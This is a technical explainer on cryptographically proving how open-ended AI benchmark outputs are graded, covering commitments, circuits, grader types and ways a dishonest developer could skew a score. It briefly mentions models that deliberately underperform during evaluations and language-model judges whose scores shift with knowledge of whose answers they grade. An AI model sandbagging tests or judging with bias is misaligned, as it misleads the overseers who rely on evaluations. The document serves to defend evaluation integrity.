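# Proving the grading of open-ended outputs in cryptographically verified evaluations

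## What a proof of a model's test score contains, and where grading enters

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions used to test an AI model, and the model's score is usually the share it answers correctly. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model computes, anyone with the hardware can repeat the test. Many developers keep their weights secret, so readers have to trust the reported score, and a dishonest developer could make up the model's outputs or the score itself. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a cryptographic remedy. The developer publishes a short value that commits it to the secret weights, runs the test, and attaches to the results a proof that a model with exactly those weights produced them. Anyone can check the proof without seeing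 the weights or running the test again.

The prover, normally the developer, runs the evaluation and produces the proof. The verifier, who may be a customer, an auditor or a regulator, checks the proof. Most such proofs cover inference, the computation by which a model turns an input into an output. Computing a score also requires a grader, the function that decides whether each output is right. The grade can be wrong or dishonest even when the proof of inference is valid.

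### One question, from the weights to the score

Take a question from an imaginary arithmetic test: how many minutes are there in a day and a half? The answer key, which is the list of reference answers, holds 2160 for it. Five steps lead from the model to the published score. (A token is a word or fragment of a word, which the model handles as a number.)

| Step | What happens | Does an inference proof cover it? |
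|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The prover publishes a short value that fixes the weights. | Yes, the proof refers to this value. |
| Inference | The model computes a reply to the question, one token at a time. | Yes |
| Output | The tokens become text: "A day has 1,440 minutes, so the answer is 2,160." | The tokens, yes. The conversion to text usually lies outside. |
| Grading | The grader takes the question, the text and the key, and returns 1 or 0. | No |
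| Averaging | The prover adds up the marks and divides by the number of questions. | No |

This output contains two numbers, 1,440 and the correct answer, 2,160. A grader that searches for the exact characters 2160 returns 0 because of the comma. A grader that takes the first number also returns 0. A grader that takes the last number and deletes the comma returns 1. The inference proof is the same in all three cases, so a verifier who holds only that proof cannot tell which grader the prover used, or whether the prover used one at all. A prover can also raise the average score by dropping questions that the model failed, and every remaining proof still verifies.

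### Commitments, proofs and circuits

The short value that fixes the weights is called a commitment. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a paper on auditing language-model services, gives a common construction. To commit to a message m, the prover picks a random value r, appends it to m and publishes c = Hash(m‖r). A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, and nobody can feasibly recover the data from the string. The commitment is binding because the prover cannot find a different message that fits the same c. It is also hiding because the random value prevents an outsider from guessing m and testing the guess. For a model, m is all the weights. The same method can fix an answer key, a set of tests or a grading instruction before the evaluation begins.

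An inference proof ties an output to such a commitment. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes a setting in which the public statement has four parts: the model's architecture (the layout of its layers), the input x, the output y and the commitment to the weights. The verifier accepts exactly when there are weights that open the commitment and make the architecture produce y from x. The witness is the private data that makes the statement true, here the weights and any intermediate values the proof system needs.

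A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing about the witness beyond the truth of the statement. A proof system has soundness if a false statement passes only with negligible probability. Solberg (2026) calculates a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for *Sable*, a proof system for language models, under an idealised model of the hash function. Soundness does not imply zero knowledge, and Sable is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that a prover who used it on closed weights would leak them after about 20,000 proofs.

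The only part of the model that the statement covers is its committed weights. Gong and colleagues exploit this by filling a large declared architecture with a small model and inert padding, so that the provider does only the small model's computation but still produces valid proofs for the large one. The test score is still valid, since the committed model achieved it, but the proof doesn't support a claim about the model's size. A proof also can't show whether the developer trained the model to do well on one particular benchmark, as South and colleagues acknowledge.

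To prove a computation, the prover first needs it as a set of equations, which cryptographers call a circuit. The numbers in the equations belong to a finite field. In the simplest case these are the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, for some prime p, and any result of p or more wraps round, leaving only its remainder after division by p. Suppose that p is 97 and that a toy "model" has two secret weights, w₁ and w₂. On the public input (3, 5) it computes 3w₁ + 5w₂, and the prover claims that the output is 31. The circuit has three equations:

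- a = 3 · w₁
- b = 5 · w₂
- a + b = 31

The weights (2, 5) satisfy the equations, with a = 6 and b = 25, and these four numbers are the witness. But the weights (7, 2) also satisfy them, with a = 21 and b = 10, so without a commitment the prover could pick new weights for every question. The circuit therefore includes further equations that compute the hash of the weights and require it to equal the published hash, so a prover who committed to (2, 5) cannot switch to (7, 2).

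A prover who had committed to the weights (0, 45) could still falsely claim an output of 31, because the true output, 225, leaves the remainder 31 when divided by 97. Real circuits therefore need range checks, which keep every value small enough that no sum can wrap around. This matters in practice because the prime in Sable is close to 2³¹ and a single sum inside a language model can reach 2²⁹. Solberg has to attach bounds to every relation in the circuit.

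The verifier checks the equations in combination, not individually. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes a typical shortcut for matrix multiplication, one of the heaviest operations in a neural network. The entries of the claimed product become the coefficients of a polynomial in z, and the two matrices the model multiplied give a second polynomial. The polynomials are identical exactly when the product is right. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d values of z, so comparing them at one random z, drawn from a field far larger than d, almost certainly exposes any error. For an a × n matrix times an n × b matrix, this reduces the number of equations from the order of anb to the order of an + nb.

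The prover must not know z before fixing the matrices. In practice, the random values come from a hash of what the prover has already fixed, which is called the Fiat–Shamir transform. The prover can then publish a single file that anyone can check later without exchanging messages with the prover.

Finite fields hold whole numbers, but language models normally compute with floating-point numbers, whose rounded results can change with the software and with the other requests in the same batch. Provers therefore replace the model with an integer version that has public rounding rules, lookup tables for the more awkward functions and, if the model samples its words at random, a fixed seed. They prove the score of this integer version, so its closeness to the original has to be measured separately. Solberg found that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, chose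 the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. On two benchmarks, the integer versions of two later Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals.

Hand-made circuits work well for a neural network, whose computation is long but regular, but badly for ordinary software, which has loops, branches and libraries. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, removes the need to design a circuit for each program. Its designers write one circuit for a simple processor, and the prover compiles an existing program (the guest program) into that processor's instructions. The proof then establishes that the processor, given this program and these inputs, produced this output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, tried both approaches for checking mathematical proofs. They wrote a small checker in a language made for zero-knowledge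 circuits, and they ran an existing checker for Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof, inside a zkVM. Both approaches worked, but they ran into different limits of the current tools.

Hardware can supply similar evidence. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor that signs a statement of which code it ran. It works at close to normal speed, as *IMMACULATE* notes, but the verifier has to trust the hardware.

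### Packaging the proofs of a whole test

South and colleagues presented their system as the first end-to-end demonstration of evaluation proofs for arbitrary machine-learning models. Its proofs are zkSNARKs, short zero-knowledge proofs that require no back-and-forth messages between prover and verifier. A toolkit called ezkl converts the model into a circuit and generates a large proving key for making proofs and a small verification key for checking them. The keys depend on public parameters that many contributors generate together, each adding secret randomness. The system is secure as long as at least one contributor has destroyed their secret.

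The prover runs the model on the test as usual and, for each inference, records a witness and makes one proof. Every proof includes the same hash of the weights. Recording a witness takes very little computation, so the prover can finish the test and compute the proofs afterwards, many in parallel.

Who does the grading depends on what the prover does with the finished proofs. The simplest option is to publish them all as a bundle, together with the model's outputs and the verification key. The verifier then checks the proofs, compares the outputs with the answer key and calculates the score. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the bundle came to less than 100 MB. The verifier does not have to trust anyone else's grader and can apply several. For example, the individual outputs of a face recognition model would let the verifier check for large differences in accuracy between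 groups of people, which an overall score may not show. The drawback is that a competitor could train a copy of the model on the published outputs.

The prover can publish one aggregated proof instead of a bundle of separate ones. An aggregation circuit takes the separate proofs, checks that all are valid and combines their outputs. The outputs stay public, so the prover gains no privacy, and the extra circuit can become quite large. South and colleagues think aggregation makes sense for posting results to a blockchain but less so for sharing a test score.

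The prover can also prove only the final metric. A custom circuit checks every inference proof, confirms that the hash of the weights never changes, compares each hidden output with its public reference answer, and releases one number, such as the accuracy. Grading therefore happens inside the proof. Because the outputs stay secret, the verifier cannot regrade them. Someone has to audit the code that computes the accuracy, and the prover has to adapt the circuit to each new output format and measure.

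Grading needs to be proved when the outputs, the key, the tests or the grader must stay secret, or when grading takes too much compute for each verifier to repeat. If the outputs and the key are public and the grader is a deterministic program that takes little compute, the bundle is enough, because every verifier can grade for themselves.

The difficulty of the metric proof depends on the test. MMLU is multiple-choice, so the model can answer each question with a single token, the letter of its chosen answer. Each answer takes one inference and one proof, and grading it means comparing two whole numbers. South and colleagues therefore found such tests straightforward to prove. In HumanEval, the model writes code, which is scored by running it. A bundle is still easy to make because the prover can publish the proofs for all the tokens, and the verifier can then read the code and run it.

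Hiding the code while proving its score is, in their words, "much harder". The circuit has to verify a separate inference proof for every token. It also has to check their order, making sure that each inference's input contains the tokens produced by the earlier ones; otherwise a prover could splice together pieces of different answers. Finally, it has to prove that the code ran correctly and gave the stated result. This last step requires a proof about the execution of an arbitrary program rather than the neural network, and because the model wrote that program, nobody knew what it would be when the circuit was designed.

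In 2024 the computation required was enough by itself to limit such proofs to toy models. The experiments used a version of nanoGPT, a small program for reproducing GPT-2, with about 250,000 parameters. One proof took 2,781 seconds (46 minutes) and required a 219 GB proving key, although the verifier could check the result in 2.7 seconds. Each proof covered one token, so a 100-token function would have taken about 77 hours if the prover worked on one token at a time. Researchers have since proved inference for much larger models. Solberg covers whole replies from models of about 32 billion parameters, and reports that FlashProve, the system behind Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters.

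### Open-ended output and three kinds of grader

Output is open-ended when it has no fixed form or length and many different texts can deserve the same mark. Computer programs, mathematical proofs and article summaries are open-ended, but a lone multiple-choice letter is not. The reply about the minutes in a day and a half is also open-ended, because many different sentences could state the one number in the answer key. Even a multiple-choice test yields open-ended output if the model reasons in writing before choosing a letter. To grade open-ended output, the grader has to compute more about the text than whether it equals a stored answer.

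The grader also has to receive the complete text. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply and the rule that determines when the model stops. According to Solberg, a reply that someone has cut short in FlashProve still verifies, as a shorter reply. Cutting a reply short could change its mark, for instance if the model gives the right answer and then retracts it.

Graders for open-ended output fall into three kinds, and each requires proving a different computation. The simplest is a fixed rule, such as "take the last number, delete the commas, compare with the key". Many fixed rules find the answer in the surrounding text with a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. Fixed rules are the easiest graders to turn into a circuit because they are short and give everyone the same result. However, they misgrade answers phrased in ways their author did not foresee, and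 the proof then certifies the wrong mark.

For code and formal mathematics, the grader is a program that runs the model's code against unit tests (small checks that compare the code's results with expected ones) or passes a formal proof to a checker such as Lean's. A zkVM suits this work because the prover can reuse existing software. However, unit tests execute the model's code alongside the grader, so that code may be able to interfere with the grader.

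The third kind of grader is a language model, called a judge, which assesses qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a rule or a program, such as whether a summary is faithful or advice is safe. The judge receives the question, the output and usually a rubric (a written set of criteria), and returns a verdict. Proving the grade requires a second inference proof, with its own commitments to the judge's weights and instructions. That proof can establish which verdict the judge produced, but the verdict may still depend on things that shouldn't affect it. In a pilot study, *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) found that on certain tasks language-model judges changed their scores when told whose answers they were grading.

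## Write down the claim to be proved and commit the grader

Proving the grades is worth the effort mainly when something used in grading has to stay secret, usually because the answers are hazardous, the test items are unpublished or the grader is confidential.

A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon needs an answer key, but publishing the key would amount to publishing a manual. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes that experts publish only a hash of each correct answer, so that anyone can hash a model's answer and check for a match. To slow guessing, Bricman suggests a hash function that takes about a minute per attempt on one processor core. That protects an obscure chemical name, but an attacker can find a yes-or-no answer in two minutes and a number such as 2160 within a week, because there are only 10,000 four-digit strings to try. The method also works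 poorly for open-ended output, because "2160" and "2,160" have unrelated hashes. The secret random value in a commitment makes guessing hopeless, but it also stops readers from checking answers themselves, so someone who knows the answers has to prove the grades.

Secrecy also keeps a test out of the training data. A model that saw the questions in training may score higher than it would on new ones. In its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, mentions private questions or answers as a way to reduce this risk. South and colleagues suggest that a company or regulator could hold an unreleased benchmark and publish only its hash. They concede that readers learn nothing from a score on a hidden test by itself. The score becomes useful when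 two models have taken the test with the same hash, or when further proofs establish facts about the questions.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) deals with a confidential grader. An AI system helps assess grant proposals, and an applicant or appeal board has to rely on its assessment without seeing the model.

### The statement

The running example is a test of 500 items. Of these, 200 are short-answer questions like the one about the minutes in a day and a half, 200 are coding tasks with hidden unit tests, and 100 are free-text questions, whose answers a language-model judge marks against a rubric. Each item earns 0 or 1 mark. An independent auditor wrote the test and wants to keep it off the internet. The developer keeps the model's weights secret and acts as prover. Suppose the model earns 148 marks on the short answers, 116 on the coding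 tasks and 61 on the free text, for a total of 325, or 65.0%.

The public part of the statement contains four commitments: C_W to the weights, C_X to the items, C_K to the references and C_G to the grader. A reference is whatever the grader checks an output against, such as an answer from the key, a set of unit tests or a rubric. The public part also contains the generation settings d, the number of items N and the total mark T. The prover claims that there exist weights W, items x₁ … x_N, references k₁ … k_N, a grader G, outputs y₁ … y_N and grades g₁ … g_N such that:

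1. W, the items, the references and G open the four commitments;
2. yᵢ = M(W, xᵢ, d) for every i from 1 to N, where M is the declared architecture;
3. gᵢ = G(xᵢ, yᵢ, kᵢ) for every i from 1 to N;
4. g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N = T.

The published score is the mean, T/N. An inference proof covers line 2 and the part of line 1 that concerns the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for proving a simpler statement of the same kind, that committed weights attain a value v of an agreed objective on given test sequences. The default objective is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each next token. The loss is computed directly from the model's probabilities, so there is no reply to grade.

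The words "for every i from 1 to N" are essential because a statement requiring only that each graded item belong to the committed list would let the prover count an easy item twice and leave out a hard one. Line 4 uses the total because division in a finite field does not give an ordinary fraction. With the prime 97 from the toy circuit, 325/500, or 13/20, is 54, because 20 × 54 = 1,080, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 97. The verifier can divide 325 by 500 outside the proof.

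For the 500-item test, the fields are as follows.

| Part | Public | Private (the witness) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Architecture, rounding rules, commitment to the weights | The weights |
| Items | N = 500, the split 200/200/100, commitment to the ordered list | The questions |
| Generation | Prompt template, token limit, sampling rule, random seed | The 500 outputs |
| Short answers | Extraction and comparison rules, commitment to the key | The 200 reference answers |
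| Coding tasks | Program that runs the tests, library versions, step limit, commitment to the tests | The unit tests |
| Free text | Hash of the judge's weights, commitment to the rubric | The rubric and the judge's written verdicts |
| Result | Total of 325, the three subtotals, number of empty and truncated outputs | The 500 separate marks |

The random values that open the commitments are also private. In this example, the grader's code is public and the judge is an open-weight model, so any verifier can recompute their hashes. If the grader were confidential, its code would move to the right-hand column and only C_G would stay public.

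The claim should also state whether a higher or lower result is better. South and colleagues write their general claim as a mean error, for which lower is better, whereas the 65.0% here is an accuracy. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a shared format for evaluation results, records the direction of every metric for this reason. It gives the example of 0.31, which is a good score for toxicity but a poor one for the share of coding tasks solved.

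### Who fixes each part, and in what order

For a cryptographic proof, the auditor should fix everything that determines a mark, and the developer should fix everything that determines the model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) divides the work the same way for evaluations inside hardware enclaves. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and data, the provider supplies the model, and a public log receives one result bound to the hashes of the code, data and model.

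| Object | Who fixes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Item list, in order, with N | Auditor | Commits before the developer commits the weights, and shows the developer the items afterwards |
| Answer key, unit tests, rubric | Auditor | As for the items |
| Grader code, extraction rules, judge's weights | Auditor | Publishes or commits before the weights |
| Marks for empty, truncated or unreadable outputs | Auditor, in the grader code | Before the weights |
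| Aggregation rule and number of attempts per item | Auditor | Before the weights |
| Prompt template, token limit, sampling rule | Auditor and developer together | Before the developer sees the items |
| Weights and their integer version | Developer | After the auditor's commitments and before seeing the items |
| Random seed | Neither party alone | After the weights |

Liang and colleagues use a similar order. Their auditor first fixes the objective and the range of acceptable values, then the developer commits to the weights, and the auditor chooses the test sequences only after that. A developer who knew the sequences earlier could train the model on them. In the table, the auditor commits to the items before the developer commits to the weights, and reveals them later. This also protects the developer, because an auditor who had already seen the model could choose questions or edit the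 key to make it fail.

Neither party should be able to choose the seed. The auditor can commit to a secret random number a in the first round and reveal it with the items. The seed for item i is then Hash(a‖C_W‖i). The developer does not know a when committing to the weights, and the auditor does not know C_W when committing to a, so neither can control the seed.

The developer needs the answer key to prove the grades, because the key is part of the witness. If the weights, items, settings and seed are all fixed before the developer receives the key, and generation is deterministic, each item has only one possible output, so the developer can't use the key to change any answer. The developer can still train the next model on the key, so the auditor should not reuse those items. An enclave can grade without showing the developer the key, but this requires trusting the hardware.

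An evaluator can still improve the rubric before committing to it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts that evaluators may have to refine a rubric after seeing early outputs, and that a prompt that works for one model may work badly for another. It asks them to make these changes using separate data. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for exploration, then 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. These percentages are only rough guides, since they can add up to the whole set, and the network says the absolute number of tuning items matters more. In the example, the auditor would write extra items, use them to settle the prompts and the rubric, and commit the 500 only when both are final. The final prompts can differ between models, but the network requires the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders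 for all of them.

The items in a published benchmark are available before the developer fixes the weights, whatever the parties do, so the developer could have trained on them. Commitments still prevent later changes to the answer key or the grader.

### What happens when a part stays open

The item list is probably what statements most often leave out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, published in April 2025, reports a score of 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model repairs real software and unit tests check the repair. It discloses that the score omits 23 tasks that would not run on the company's systems, and that counting them as failures gives 52.1%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, reports on its page *SWE-bench Verified* that such omissions were fairly common. GPT-5's score rested on 477 tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7's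 on 489 and Epoch AI's own runs on 484, while later Anthropic releases used all 500. All these omissions had technical reasons, and the developers disclosed them. But if the statement did not fix the list, a developer could drop 23 failed items from the example and publish 325/477, or 68.1%.

The auditor has to commit to the items themselves, because a recipe for selecting them may not give the same list twice. When Batzner and colleagues used the original recipe to rerun a benchmark on matching product descriptions, they got different items from those in the official records. They traced the difference to a change in how the data-processing software ordered rows.

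Excluding unreadable answers is another way to shrink the denominator. Schnabl and colleagues measured 51.4% for a compressed Llama model on MMLU, or 57.4% if they excluded responses that their program could not parse, which implies that about one response in ten was unparseable. Empty replies can also come from the serving software. In official records for one reasoning benchmark, Batzner and colleagues found that all the Pythia model's completions were empty and had scored zero, but their own rerun produced text and scores that were low but above zero. The grader code must therefore assign a mark to the empty string, to a reply that reaches the token limit and to a reply with no recognisable answer.

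A key edited after the run can turn failures into passes. In the example, changing ten reference answers to match the model's wrong replies would raise the score from 65.0% to 67.0%. Honest auditors also need to correct keys and tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not consistently solve them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, even though three experts had reviewed each task before the benchmark came out. Corrections should go into a new version with its own commitment, and the old score should stay linked to the old version. Every model in a comparison then needs a score on the new version.

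Swapping the grader can move a score further than any of these. On MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the default judge, GPT-4o, and 46.2% when OpenAI replaced that judge with o3-mini. The change also narrowed GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-4o from 10.5 points to 6.3. OpenAI judged o3-mini more accurate on the samples it inspected, and published both sets of results. The method of extracting answers can matter as much as the judge. On the science test GPQA, GPT-4o's score rose from about 46% to 54% when a model replaced a regular expression for extracting answers, while GPT-4.1's changed by less than a point. Batzner and colleagues cite an even larger gap between whole test programs, which gave the same Llama model 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU.

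VAIL's *Verifiable Evals*, a company blog post, says that changing the evaluation tool "would break the proof". That is true only if the statement contains a commitment to the tool. Without C_G, the prover can satisfy line 3 with any grader, including one that always returns 1.

The aggregation rule needs the same care. The example's 65.0% weights all items equally, but averaging the percentages of the three parts gives 64.3%. The number of attempts can change the score far more. A model that solves a task half the time scores 50% on it with one attempt, but about 97% if the rule counts any success in five attempts. The choice of denominator also affects perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Batzner and colleagues show that the same total loss for Llama-2-7B gives a perplexity of 5.47 when averaged over tokens and 8.79 when averaged over words.

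Even when all of this is fixed, a developer might run the evaluation many times and report only the best run. Suppose that 100 of the 500 items are equally likely to come out right or wrong, depending on the seed, and the other 400 never change. The total then has a standard deviation of 5 marks, and the best of 20 runs averages about 9 marks, or nearly two percentage points, above the mean. A proof of that run would be valid but would not reveal that the other 19 took place.

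*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred, and Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Selection raises the expected published score even if all the versions are equally good, because the expected maximum of several noisy scores is higher than the expected value of any one. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

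The seed rule removes the gain from rerunning the same weights, since a second run gives the same total. Different weights require a new commitment, so the auditor can publish a log of all commitments and demand a result for each. This corresponds to the first reform Singh and colleagues propose, a ban on withdrawing scores after submission. Limiting the number of runs also protects the answer key. Bricman points out that someone who sees only the number of correct answers can change one answer and check whether the count falls. If the test is public, the developer can still try many versions of the model privately before committing to one, and a proof about the final run can't rule that out.

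### High scores, low scores and a grader with one provable result

A developer advertising a model wants a high score, but may want a low one if the test measures a dangerous capability, such as planning a cyberattack, because a high score could delay the release or bring stricter rules. As Bricman argues, underestimating the risk makes misuse easier, and overestimating it sacrifices useful applications.

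Rules that are cautious for an advertisement can therefore be lax for a safety test. OpenAI described counting its 23 omitted tasks as failures as the conservative choice, which is right for a coding score. If the benchmark had measured a dangerous skill, the cautious choice would have been to count them as successes, giving a score of about 56.7%. The result in the example therefore includes the number of empty and truncated outputs, so that readers can work out the score with all of them counted as failures or all as successes. A missing proof must never count as a zero, because a developer could then lower the score by declining to prove the successes. The verifier should accept a proof only if it covers all 500 items.

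For the same reason, exactly one grade must satisfy the equations of the grader's circuit for any given question, output and reference. Suppose the output is "A day has 1,440 minutes, so the answer is 2,160", the key is 2,160, and the circuit lets the prover choose which number in the text to compare with the key. The prover could choose 2,160 to get a pass or 1,440 to get a fail, and both proofs would verify with the same weights, output, key and grader code. Cryptographers call such a circuit underconstrained. To enforce the rule "take the last number", the circuit must also check that no other number follows the chosen one.

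Program-based graders and judges can leave similar gaps. If the prover can choose the time limit for unit tests, it can make correct code fail by setting a short one. The statement should fix the limit as a number of processor steps, because a limit in seconds would depend on the machine. If the judge samples its output at random, its seed must be derived from the commitments, as the model's is. Otherwise, the prover can rerun the judge until it gets the verdict it wants.

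With these choices removed, soundness covers false values that are too high as well as those that are too low. Liang and colleagues prove that a dishonest developer has only a negligible chance of getting a value accepted if it differs from the one the committed weights attain. Their auditor sets the acceptable range before seeing the weights, so nobody can change it afterwards.

The developer can still influence the true score through the model and its settings. A prompt that the model misunderstands, a low token limit or a safety filter that makes it refuse will produce a low score with a valid proof. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that such settings can hide the model's abilities, and asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on. For a dangerous-capability test, the auditor should therefore tune the prompt and settings to get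 the model's best performance, then make the final decision on them. Schnabl and colleagues also mention models that deliberately underperform during evaluations. If the committed weights produce that behaviour, the developer can prove only the low score.

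## Pass the model's output to the grader and compare it with the answer key

In the statement for the 500-item test, the model produces each output in line 2 and the grader reads it in line 3. An inference proof represents the output as a list of token numbers, but most graders read text. If one circuit contains both the model and the grader, they can share the same variables. If the prover uses a special-purpose system for the model and a zkVM for the grader, there are two proofs, and the verifier needs evidence that both concern the same output.

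### From token numbers to text

One more commitment links the two proofs. For item i, the prover publishes C_Y = Hash(i‖n‖t₁…tₙ‖r), where t₁ … tₙ are the reply's n tokens and r is a random value. The inference circuit hashes the tokens the model produced and requires the result to equal C_Y. The grading circuit does the same with the tokens it grades. Since the commitment is binding, both circuits must have used the same tokens. Without this link, the prover could prove that the model wrote "I don't know", grade the text "2160" instead, and present two valid proofs. Including the item number in the hash stops the prover from grading the reply to one question against the key for another.

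Liang and colleagues join the layers inside a model in a similar way. Their proof works backwards from the output, and the claim that remains unproven after one layer must be exactly the claim that the verifier checks at the layer below. Otherwise the layers would have unrelated proofs.

The extra hashing adds little proving time. A reply of 1,000 tokens takes up about 4,000 bytes, and BLAKE3, the hash function in Solberg's system, processes 64 bytes per step. Proving one step's equations in Solberg's circuit takes 2.8 microseconds, so the reply needs about 0.2 milliseconds. This estimate excludes the time to commit to the circuit's intermediate values, which Solberg has not measured.

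Existing systems would need a small change to publish C_Y. Solberg's public statement lists the reply's tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a newer system that checks samples of a model's ordinary floating-point computation and needs no integer version. Its public statement contains the visible response, while the full list of tokens, including any hidden reasoning, is part of the witness. Publishing the reply is enough if the verifier may read the outputs. If the outputs must stay secret, the inference proof has to contain the commitment instead of the reply.

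The prompt needs the same care, because the auditor writes it as text but the model takes tokens as input. Solberg tells verifiers to convert the prompt into tokens themselves and to reject a proof if its token sequence has anything hidden before the prompt. Otherwise, a developer who already has the answer key could put the answers in a hidden system prompt. In the 500-item test, the auditor can commit to the items as lists of tokens, provided the developer declares its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) beforehand. Song's system converts control markers and ordinary text separately, so the characters of an end-of-turn marker in a question cannot become the marker itself.

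To recover the text of the reply, the grading circuit uses a public vocabulary table with one row per token number, giving the token's bytes and their count. Suppose that token 5 stands for "2", token 9 for a comma and token 12 for "160". For the reply 5, 9, 12, the prover supplies three rows and has to show that each occurs in the table. The circuit compresses every row into a single number, using random coefficients. Call the supplied numbers a₁ … aₙ, and let m(v) be the number of times the prover used table row v. The circuit then checks, at a random Z, that

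Σ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σ m(v)/(Z − v),

where the left side runs over the reply and the right side over the table. An invented row adds a term on the left that nothing on the right can cancel, so the two sides almost certainly differ. Solberg points out one exception: p copies of the same false row add up to p/(Z − a), which is zero in the field. A proof therefore has to keep the number of lookups in each such check below p.

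The circuit also fixes where each token's bytes go. The first token starts at position 0 and each later token starts where the previous one ended, so the prover cannot drop or reorder any of them. The three rows in the example combine to give "2,160". The table holds bytes rather than characters because a token may contain just part of a character, such as an accented letter or an emoji.

The verifier must know which table the prover used to convert token numbers to bytes. Liang and colleagues have their verifier rebuild every public lookup table, since a prover who chose the table could control the results. For example, a dishonest developer could swap the bytes of two digits and turn a wrong number into the right one. Song commits to the tokenizer together with the model, but Solberg's statement covers only token numbers, so a grading statement built on it has to add a hash of the table.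 The table also needs rows for numbers that stand for no text, which it can map to the empty string. The output layer of Qwen2.5-32B has 152,064 rows and its tokenizer has 151,665 tokens, so the model could in principle choose one of 399 numbers that have no entry in the tokenizer.

Converting the key into tokens and comparing token numbers directly would reject some replies whose text matches the key exactly, because the same text can come from different tokens. For example, "2160" might be one token, "21" followed by "60", or four single digits.

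The proof also has to establish where the reply ends. Solberg's statement requires that no token before the last is a stop token and that the last is either a stop token or the one that reaches the length limit. Otherwise, a developer who wanted a low score could cut the reply short. For example, if the grader takes the last number in the text, cutting "A day has 1,440 minutes, so the answer is 2,160" at the comma after "minutes" would make the grader read 1,440 and return 0. Some tests also stop generation at a chosen string, such as the heading of the next question. Song specifies a rule that cuts the text at the first match, even when the string begins in the middle of a token, but the current implementation excludes strings chosen by the user. A grading circuit can apply the cut itself, because the tokens after the cut have no effect on those before it, but this requires the prover to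 do some unnecessary inference.

Finally, the inference proof must cover every token exactly. Song's system checks random samples and, at its default setting, accepts a response even if the provider has replaced just under half of the generated tokens. It is designed to catch providers who save money by using a cheaper model, and Song says it does not prevent small changes to the output, but a single token can decide a grade. The default draws 105 samples from each of three pools. If 105 of them fall on a 200-token reply, they miss a single altered token 59% of the time, and a dishonest prover can abandon an attempt in which they hit it and start again. Lowering the tolerance to one token in ten makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work and still allows enough changes to alter the answer.

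### Testing whether two values are equal

The simplest grader returns 1 if the answer equals the key and 0 otherwise. A circuit has no "if", so the prover supplies the grade e and the equations force it to be right. Let d be the difference between the answer and the key. The prover also supplies a helper value v, and the circuit requires:

- d · v = 1 − e
- d · e = 0

If the answer matches, d is 0 and the first equation gives e = 1. If it doesn't match, the second equation forces e to be 0, and the first holds when v is the inverse of d, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by d. In the toy field with p = 97, if the key is 31 and the answer is 36, then d = 5 and v = 39, because 5 × 39 = 195, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97.

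Without the second equation, the prover could pass the wrong answer 36 by setting v = 0 and e = 1. The first equation prevents a developer who wants a low score from failing a correct answer by setting e = 0. Solberg's circuit tests equality without an inverse. When the prover declares two numbers a and b unequal, the circuit requires a − b − 1 or b − a − 1 to lie in a small range starting at 0. If the numbers are equal, both expressions are −1, which is p − 1 in the field and outside the range.

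A circuit has a fixed size, so it pads every string answer to the same length, say 16 bytes. The padding must be a byte that never occurs in an answer, because if it were the character "0", "216" would become equal to "2160". In a field with a 31-bit prime, each element can hold three bytes, so the circuit compares six pairs of elements and multiplies the six results. For long strings, it can use the same polynomial shortcut as for matrix multiplication, with the bytes as coefficients. Solberg draws random values from a field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, which would make the chance of a false match between two 16-byte strings about 2⁻¹²⁰.

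The circuit has to open the auditor's commitment to the answer key k, and can then compare k with the model's answer directly. If it only compared hashes, it would append r to the answer, hash the result and check whether it matched the auditor's published Hash(k‖r). A match would prove a pass, but a developer who wanted a fail could supply the wrong r, and even a correct answer would then give a different hash.

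### Making "1,000" equal "1000.0"

Exact comparison rejects answers that differ from the key only in form, so graders normalise the text first. The circuit converts capitals to lower case by looking up each byte in a 256-row table. The same table can mark spaces and commas for deletion, and the circuit then renumbers the remaining bytes. Full-width digits, which are common in Japanese text, take three bytes each, so they need a rule that covers all three bytes together. Units are even harder to handle, because a rule that deletes the word after a number accepts "2160 hours" as well as "2160 minutes". The circuit should instead check the unit against a list that the auditor has committed to along with the key.

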